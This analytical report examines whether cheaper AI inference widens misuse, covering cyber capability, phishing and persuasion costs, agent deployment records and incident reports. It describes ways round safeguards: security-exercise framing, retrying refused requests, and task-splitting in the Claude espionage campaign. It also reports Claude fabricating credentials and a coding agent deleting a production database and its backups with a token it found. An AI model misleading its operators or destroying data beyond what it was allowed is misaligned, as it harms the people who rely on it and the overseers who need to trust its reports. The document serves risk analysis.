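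Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months, using an index that combines Epoch AI's cybersecurity results. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

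AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This is closer to Lee and Barry's estimate than it looks, because they count back from October, whereas AISI compares release dates. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, would have a lag of four or five months by AISI's method.

Even when the lag is short, open-weight models can still be less capable than closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

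An attacker who waits for an open model can save money as well as avoid the provider's controls. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The closed model's safeguards only delay an attacker whose target will still be vulnerable in five months.

Open-weight models can have safeguards, but these have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent testers had similar experiences. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their work was a security exercise and met no refusals. AISI got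 past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

### Cheap messages and expensive audiences

Fraud is cheap to automate if the only cost is writing the messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had five models each write 105 personalised phishing emails and put the price at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. This looks slightly low, because at the GPT-4o rate the paper quotes, $30 per million output tokens, $0.004 buys only about 130 tokens and leaves nothing for the prompt. But even at several times that price, a thousand emails would cost less than $20. The cost per victim would also depend on how many emails reach their targets and how many people fall for them.

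Romance scams take a lot of labour because the fraudster has to build trust over days or weeks. Criminal groups often force trafficked workers to do this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long experiment in which 22 people each chatted with a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the greater trust in the agent doesn't show that people would have handed over their savings.

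The experiment has no published cost. If each reply cost as much as the agent step priced earlier for GPT-6 Luna, an agent that sent 100 replies a day for a week would cost 38 cents. Automation might therefore remove the largest expense of running such a scam, but the fraudster would still need to find victims and collect the money.

Inference can be a small part of the cost of political persuasion. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost about $3.68, including $0.05 for inference. Based on survey experiments, they assumed that one conversation in 20 changes a vote, which gives a cost of $74 per vote. Other versions, including one that paid people $1 to take part, gave $48 to $53 per vote. They estimate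 that conventional campaigning costs about $100 per vote, so the chatbot is cheaper, but free inference would reduce the $74 by only $1.

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach its users without paying for an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such a company could covertly change its users' views. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then divided them into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

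The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale of opinion, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But people who received the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing mention seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less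 willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues studied only one policy and deliberately gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, so a more determined company might have a larger effect. On the other hand, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change. They did not test agents that seek people out, such as networks of fake accounts. Still, their result suggests that a low price per conversation is a very poor guide to the price of changing someone's mind in ordinary life.

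The three projects below would respond very differently if inference became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed:

| Result | Cost in the study | Cost with inference ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One exploitable smart contract (Xiao and colleagues) | $1,738 | $174 |
| One Firefox exploit, including a share of set-up (Ament and colleagues) | $17,000 | $1,700 |
| One changed vote (Chen and colleagues) | $74 | $73 |

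The first two rows exclude the researchers' labour, and including it would make the fall smaller. Still, the effect on access should be much stronger for attacks on software, where an agent can do most of the work on a computer, than for anything that requires people's attention.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders pay the same prices for inference as attackers, so a price cut does not necessarily favour either side. In the smart-contract experiment, an owner could have checked a contract for $1.22 before putting it into use, while an attacker had to spend $1,738 on average to find one worth attacking. If every owner had paid for the check and fixed what it found, the attacker would have spent $3,476 and found no contract worth attacking.

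But cheaper inference helps protect a contract only if its owners run the check and act on the result. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one vulnerable contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the second contract, someone else exploited it and took about $1,000.

Fixing a flaw can also cost more than exploiting it. In *CyberChainBench*, exploiting flaws with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 per case, and patching them cost $21.86. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender usually has to keep the rest of the program working. Puri adds that many organisations lack the staff or money to adopt AI defences, and that defence is inherently harder in some areas. For instance, distributing a vaccine to a whole population may be much harder than releasing a pathogen.

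Early access to the strongest models gives defenders one advantage that attackers cannot buy. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Such a head start lasts at most the months it takes open-weight models to catch up. Finding a flaw in that period helps only if the fix also reaches users in time.

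The Firefox experiment shows how a fast attacker can exploit a defender's work, since the agent learned about the flaws from the published fixes. Ament and colleagues do not say which side gains overall, but they recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, while GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt took 12 hours.

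## Scans and usage records: who is running agents

People and companies used far more AI in 2026 than the year before, but the available records are a much better measure of token use than of the number of deployers. On one large gateway for model access, token use grew about 2.5-fold from April to July, while the average price per token ended roughly where it began. The clearest evidence of new users comes from inside a single company. Internet scans have found tens of thousands of privately run models, but they don't show whether that number is growing.

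These records can help test the claim that more people and organisations can now run agents, but they are hard to interpret. A tenfold rise in token use could come from ten times as many deployers or from the same deployers doing ten times as much.

### What an internet scan can see

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. A scanner can then find the machine by trying one internet address after another. When Ollama responds, the scanner requests a list of the installed models and their capabilities.

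SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports on 293 days of such scanning by security researchers working with Censys, a company that maps the internet. They found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A host here is whatever responds at one internet address.

Most of these hosts did not stay visible for long. The scan detected 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. About 5,000 of those were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average.

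The total of 175,108 probably overstates the number of owners, because home internet connections often change address and one machine can appear as several hosts. It also counts someone who opened Ollama to the internet for an afternoon the same as a company that ran it all year. The persistent core of 23,000 better reflects the machines in steady use, though it will leave out some home computers whose address kept changing.

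The scan also misses every machine whose owner kept the default setting or put it behind a firewall, as well as machines that run models through other programs. Nobody knows what share of Ollama users expose their machines, so the count can't be scaled up to estimate how many people run models privately. Careful owners, including any who want to hide what they are doing, are the least likely to appear in the scan.

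### Why the earlier count was so much lower

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported 10,600 exposed Ollama hosts in September 2025. The later total is more than 16 times as high, mostly because the researchers counted differently.

In a single-day snapshot, Censys found 21,100 hosts, over half of them in one Amazon network. More than 70% of the hosts in that network offered at least 49 internet services, whereas no host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left 10,600.

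The SentinelLABS total includes every host that appeared at any point in 293 days. If 10,000 machines are online at any time and 500 of them are replaced by new ones each day, a snapshot will find 10,000, but a 293-day scan will find 156,000 without any growth.

The long scan made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If it recorded each reachable host about once a day, roughly 24,700 hosts were online on average, close to the 21,100 that Censys found before removing decoys. The core hosts fit this assumption, as they appeared about 240 times each. SentinelLABS does not report removing decoys, so the number of real machines could be much lower.

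Neither count therefore shows that more people are running models at home or on rented machines. To measure growth, researchers would have to repeat the same scan with the same filter. In the long scan, the average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the autumn, but existing owners installing more models could account for that.

### Tool settings and absent owners

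About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions from other software. Ollama reports this ability whenever the installed model supports it, and many popular models do as soon as someone downloads them. SentinelLABS treats the figure as a sign that owners have connected the models to outside systems, but the scan can't detect the harness, the separate program that would carry out the actions. Roughly 84,000 hosts could have supplied the model for an agent, but the number that did may be far smaller.

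A reachable host may still not answer questions from strangers. Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 hosts, and only about one in seven answered at least one. Censys could not tell how many of the others had timed out.

Most of these machines run small models. The most common size in the long scan was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 87% of the models running in the Censys snapshot took up less than 10 gigabytes. The most widespread families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which are older than the small models in the 2026 benchmark trials. Many of the exposed machines would therefore do poorly even on the short office jobs that newer small models can do.

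The person using a machine may not be its owner. An outsider who finds an exposed host can send it work for free while the owner pays for the electricity, and any investigation would lead to the owner first. Finding the owner can also be hard, since SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of hosts. It found at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, with standard prompts that told the model to drop its safety restrictions, though the scan could detect only prompts that the host revealed.

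### More tokens at the same average price

Companies that pass requests on to AI providers have much better records of how much people use. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. Its monthly reports, beginning with the May figures in Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), give these changes from one month to the next:

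| Month in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | almost +20% |
| June | +29% | +27% | about flat |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

Together, these changes multiplied both tokens and spending by about 2.5, so the average price in July was within a few per cent of April's. A fall in the average price can't explain the growth up to July.

The price fell steeply afterwards. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported a 23.2% drop in August. By the October edition of Vercel's index, which Woolf reproduces, a token cost 43% of what it had in April, and total spending had continued to rise. Even if spending had stayed at its July level, customers would have been using almost six times as many tokens as in April.

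Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) found that the average cost per token fell in July because customers sent more work to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have been essentially flat. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in June and again in July, 75% shifted at least a tenth of their work between models.

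A quarter of those teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, another quarter paid at least 20% more, and the median team's cost fell by only 2.9%. Typically, the teams that cut costs had been paying more than the gateway's average, and those whose costs rose had been paying less. Some teams were evidently saving money on work that a cheap model could do, while others were paying for better results.

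Vercel values all requests at list prices, so its spending figures ignore discounts. They also cover only one gateway, whose customers can switch models by changing a line of code. Companies tied to one provider may respond to prices more slowly.

### What the growth of open-weight models means

Open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April, 36% in July and 56% in August. By October, the share had passed 70%, according to the German technology news site heise online (2026). These shares alone don't show that most of this work had moved beyond any provider's control.

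In its July figures, Vercel counted four companies that served their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Customers used these as hosted models, so a provider could still see each request and refuse it. The shift to these models matters for oversight mainly because the provider was now often a Chinese company, with its own rules on what to refuse and record.

A small share of customers can also account for a large share of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, and that these models processed 29% of all tokens that month.

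In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The big cloud companies probably serve a lot of open-weight models, but Lambert has not seen them publish separate figures for these models. Models that people run on their own hardware leave no marketplace record.

### How demand responds to price

Economists measure how use responds to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −0.5, halving the price raises use by 41% and lowers total spending by 29%. If it is −1.1, halving the price more than doubles use and raises spending by 7%. People in the industry often call the second case the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal.

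Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, the marketplace that also supplied some of the price statistics. A simple comparison of cheap and expensive models would be misleading, because expensive models are usually better and attract customers for that reason. So they compared companies that sold access to the same open-weight model at different prices:

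log Q = β log P + provider's speed, delay and text limit + fixed effects

Here Q is the number of tokens a provider sold in a day, P is its price, and β is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between providers of a model and anything that changed demand for that model on a given day. The estimated elasticity was −0.55 without controls for which model was sold, and −1.11 with the full set of controls. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be on either side of −1.

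Even −1.11 overstates how much the whole market responds to price. A customer who switches to a cheaper provider counts as lost demand for the first provider and new demand for the second, though total use has not changed. OpenRouter's software also chooses cheaper providers for many customers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that lower prices probably would not raise total spending in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, since companies may take months to decide whether to use AI and how much.

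The marketplace OpenRouter halved the price of two OpenAI models, Luna and the mid-priced Terra, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and reported the results in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. OpenAI cut its own list prices three days into the offer, which brought the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, an OpenAI model that launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose only 11%.

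Those figures imply elasticities of about −1.1 for Luna and −1.9 for Terra. Both measure responses to a discount on individual models, so they have the same problem as the comparison between providers. OpenRouter reports that roughly three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. This does not by itself show that customers switched, because shares add up to 100% and a gain for some models lowers the share of others even if nobody switches. Use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly, though use of Anthropic's fell.

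Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. If use of all other models had stayed constant, total traffic would have grown by about 8%. That is a rough upper limit on how much the price cuts of 60 to 90% expanded the market at the time, and it is modest for cuts of that size.

When OpenRouter's discount ended, the price of both Luna and Terra doubled, although OpenAI's own cuts stayed in place. Customers still used an average of 38% more tokens from the two models per day over the next six days than they had during the offer. Six days is a short period, but the rise fits the idea that a price cut gets developers to try a model and most of their use comes later, once they have built it into their software.

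Figures from Ramp, which handles spending for American companies, suggest a response near −1 for businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that the price these companies paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. According to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, spending grew only 1.5% across August and September while token use kept rising. When spending is flat, use has grown just enough to offset the fall in price. Models also improved in those months, which should have raised use even if prices had not changed, so the response to price alone was probably weaker than −1.

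### Better models and easier tools

Customers often choose models that cost more. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for long agent tasks. Vercel found that customers used Kimi K3 and another new model, GLM 5.2, in significant volume at over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Use of Moonshot's models more than quadrupled that month, and Moonshot's older models lost little traffic. In May, token use on Vercel's gateway grew by a fifth even though the average price rose by about as much.

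A low price has not always been enough to win customers. In 2025, open-weight models on OpenRouter were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but their share of tokens fell from 45% in August to 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to new closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a popular programming model.

Customers also switch quickly to better new models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reported that most traffic on Vercel's gateway in November ran on models less than two months old. But a successful release mostly takes traffic from other models. On OpenRouter in 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 was the only major release that visibly raised total use above its existing trend.

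That steady trend suggests a slower cause, such as developers building agents into their products and learning what to use them for. In its May report, Vercel found that agents' share of tokens had doubled in six months to 59%, before most of the 2026 price cuts. The cause could be better software for building agents or models becoming reliable enough to use in them, and none of these records can be used to separate the two.

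Whether lower prices or better models drove the growth also has no clear answer, because a better model at the same price lowers the price of a given level of ability. Growth driven by better models would fit both the gateway's figures up to July and OpenRouter's in 2025, as the average price paid was fairly stable in both periods. The records do make it doubtful that cheap tokens alone brought in most of the new use.

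### New deployers or busier ones

The most direct evidence on this comes from Uber. Akka, a software company, relays a formula that Uber published in August for its spending on AI:

Total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

From February to August 2026, the number of Uber employees using agent tools each week grew sevenfold, and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Requests per user rose by only about a third, so most of the growth in requests came from new users. By August, the cost of a session had fallen 52% from its June peak.

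This is strong evidence that agents spread within Uber, but Uber is one company with one budget. Its employees presumably don't pay for the tokens themselves, so a lower price would have affected them only through management's decisions. Their employer can also monitor and close their accounts, so thousands of new users at Uber are a much smaller problem for an outside overseer than thousands of unconnected people with their own accounts.

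Token totals can stay level even when most of the users change. An export-control suspension made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks in June. When it returned on 1 July, its daily use on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Many of these teams may have been running other models on the gateway for months.

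At OpenRouter, more than 100,000 customers tried Luna or Terra during the discount, and 32% of them used either model in the six days after it ended. Total use rose by 38%, so the customers who stayed must have been much heavier users than those who left. If they accounted for all of the later traffic, each used on average about 4.3 times as much per day as the average customer had during the discount. OpenRouter does not say how many of these customers were new to the marketplace, so the discount could have attracted many first-time deployers or almost none.

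Spending is even more concentrated among businesses. According to Ramp figures in Fortune, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. If the number of other customers doubled and the new ones spent as much on average as the existing ones, that revenue would rise by only about 20%. Revenue could therefore grow at an ordinary monthly rate even as the number of small deployers rose sharply, and it could surge because a few big companies expanded their use.

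Marketplaces and providers have account records that could settle much of this. They could publish how many first-time customers arrived before and after each price cut, and how much those customers spent. Asking the customers why they started would help separate the effect of price from that of better models or easier software. No such records exist for people who run models on their own machines.

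## Incident reports: what cheap and fast agents have done

Agents have caused damage before their owners could react, and AI tools that search for software flaws have produced more reports than people can check. But the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involved expensive hosted models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of low prices.

Incident reports mainly test the claim that oversight becomes harder. They can't show how often agents do harm, because an incident enters the record only if someone notices it and decides to publish. Four cases compare as follows:

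| Case | Deployer | Model | Speed | Who noticed | Time to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | State-sponsored group | Hosted | Several operations a second at peak | The provider | Ten days after detection |
| Deleted database, April 2026 | Small software company | Hosted | Nine seconds | The company | 30-hour outage |
| Invented software flaws, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 55 reports in days | A security company | Unknown |
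| Flaw reports to curl, November 2026 | Anthropic, at curl's request | Hosted | 45 reports in one email | The maintainers | Several days for a first verdict |

None of them comes with a published inference bill.

### A spying campaign run on Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

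People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the detailed work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a way in, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude worked through stolen data for 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude therefore worked for 18 to 30 minutes for each minute the operator spent, so one person could have directed about 20 agents at once.

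The operators began by posing as security testers and dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed only when the activity continued. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them. As the hosted provider, Anthropic could stop the campaign, but in those ten days a single agent could have gone through the four-hour break-in stage 60 times. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked before detection.

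The attackers also had trouble overseeing their agents. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now mount such attacks. This campaign is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group behind it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. An agent step costs $0.032 with Fable 5.2, so 10,000 requests would cost about $320, a negligible amount for a state-backed group. The campaign fits the performance effect better, since an organisation that could already spy on others used agents to do it with fewer people.

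Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows signs of newcomers. The cases CyberScoop (2026) highlighted include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Anthropic explains that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. That would make attacks cheaper to set up, whatever happened to the price of inference.

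### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), it was doing a routine task when it deleted both the data and the backups with a single command.

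In the founder's account, reported in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, an AI agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which the company hadn't realised would allow this. Some of these details come from the agent's own explanation, so its reasons for acting are less certain than the result. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, although the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss.

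Ye and colleagues timed the same model at one tool call every 13 or 14 seconds in their office trials, so the whole deletion took less time than the usual gap between two actions. Someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to step in. A slower model would not have helped, because the harm came from one request. To prevent it, the company would have needed to require approval for deletions, restrict the token or keep backups where the same command could not reach them.

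This agent ran on Opus 4.6, one of the more expensive models in those trials. Low prices could still lead to more accidents of this kind by increasing the number of actions agents take. Suppose one agent action in a million destroys something important. An agent taking 8,640 actions a day would do so about once every four months, while a thousand such agents together would do so eight or nine times a day.

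### Why local cases are missing

Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because every request to Claude passed through machines it controlled. In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company would have had logs of their requests. A victim might discover the break-in, but could seldom tell from network traffic and altered files which model the attacker had used, if any.

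This difference in visibility can hide a large difference in the number of campaigns. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that providers publish one in ten of the campaigns run on hosted models, and that investigators identify the model in one in 200 of those run locally. Then 100 hosted campaigns would lead to ten published cases, and so would 2,000 local ones.

The SentinelLABS scan found prompts against safety restrictions, which are the closest thing to a record of local misuse. They are evidence of what the owners wanted, but not of what the owners did next. The lack of well-documented local attacks is therefore only weak evidence that local agents are harmless.

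Published cases involving hosted models are also a selected sample. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. WDBO quotes its warning that the cases it shares "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches attackers. Accidents usually become public because the owner complains. PocketOS's founder wrote a long post about the deletion, but a company that feared losing customers might keep quiet.

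### Twice as many software flaws

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue of software flaws, is a much fuller record than the published attacks. It shows how quickly AI can add to the work of the people who check and repair software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count for all of 2025 came to 48,150.

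FIRST, an incident response and security body, raised its median forecast for reported software vulnerabilities in 2026 from 59,427 in February to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Its researchers attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a general decline in software quality. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's volume to people searching for flaws with AI.

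VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that share, the number of exploited flaws has doubled from about 670 to about 1,400, because the total number of flaws has grown from 48,150 to 100,222. The figure omits exploitation that nobody has detected, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they use stricter criteria, but their count is rising too. They found 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026), an increase from about 11 a month to 18. The researchers think attackers may be using AI more to turn published fixes into attacks than to find unknown flaws. Ament and colleagues had an agent do this with Firefox's fixes.

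With the share of flaws exploited steady at 1.4%, defenders still have to look through about 70 flaws for each one that attackers will use, and there are now twice as many to look through.

### More reports than anyone can repair

Selected organisations got their early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic also uses Claude to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports what it finds to the people who maintain it. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

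| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws through this route, and says it lacks the capacity to report many bugs it knows are real.

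Maintainers are falling behind as well. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures passed on by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next 164 days, it reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers patched about 3. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

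Some delay in patching is normal, but even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the unpatched reports may be duplicates or describe bugs that the maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

A lower figure has circulated more widely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares these with 4,866 others that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks both sides' numbers and finds that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to the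 report, so it is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the reported flaws.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to an Anthropic statement reposted by longform.social. Slower reporting would relieve the maintainers, but the unreported flaws would stay in the software, where someone else could find them.

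### How curl coped

The clearest example of the effect on a single project is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with an estimated 30 billion installations. In May, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He was spending nearly all his working time on them. For each report, someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw appeared and publish an explanation.

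The reports were also much better than before. In earlier years, curl had received many that AI models had made up, but these had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Maintainers need more time to assess a detailed, mostly correct report than to dismiss an obvious invention. The reports are often hundreds of lines long, even for a minor problem.

In October, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November, the maintainers received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives their initial verdicts on the 45: five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

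These results help explain a dispute over Anthropic's accuracy. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a rate VulnCheck considers implausibly high. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by the project's standards. Claude was good at finding faults but often misjudged whether they mattered. The rates from curl and the outside firms aren't strictly comparable, since curl is unusually well checked and had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability.

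The volume of security reports had already changed how curl handles them. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Only serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it with the people available.

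### A public database that stopped trying to catch up

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a database in which it adds details to CVE entries, and organisations use these details to decide which flaws to repair first. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it had been unable to clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024, partly because submissions kept increasing. It said it would move the unprocessed flaws published before 1 March to a category called "Not Scheduled". It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, and to flaws in critical software and software used by federal agencies.

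Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that month that "our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Vulnerability submissions rose 263% from 2020 to 2025, according to NIST figures in SecurityWeek (2026). Much of that growth came before agents could find flaws reliably, so AI did not create the problem. Submissions were nearly a third higher again in the first three months of 2026.

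False entries can also get into vulnerability databases. The software company JFrog examined 55 flaws from a single source on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the US government's database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10 (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). Invented flaws have become rare at curl, where maintainers examine every report, but they evidently remain a problem where a flaw can enter the records before anyone has tried to reproduce it.

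### Cheaper models or better ones

The timing of the surge suggests that better models contributed more than price cuts did. Stenberg dates the surge in good reports at curl to around March 2026, and the large price cuts by DeepSeek and OpenAI came between late May and September. Models had become much better at finding flaws by then. Scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). As with the growth in token use, though, the timing can't rule out price as a cause.

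Glasswing has little to do with cheap access, because Anthropic pays for the searches itself and runs them on some of the strongest models available. It also accounts for very little of the surge, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total.

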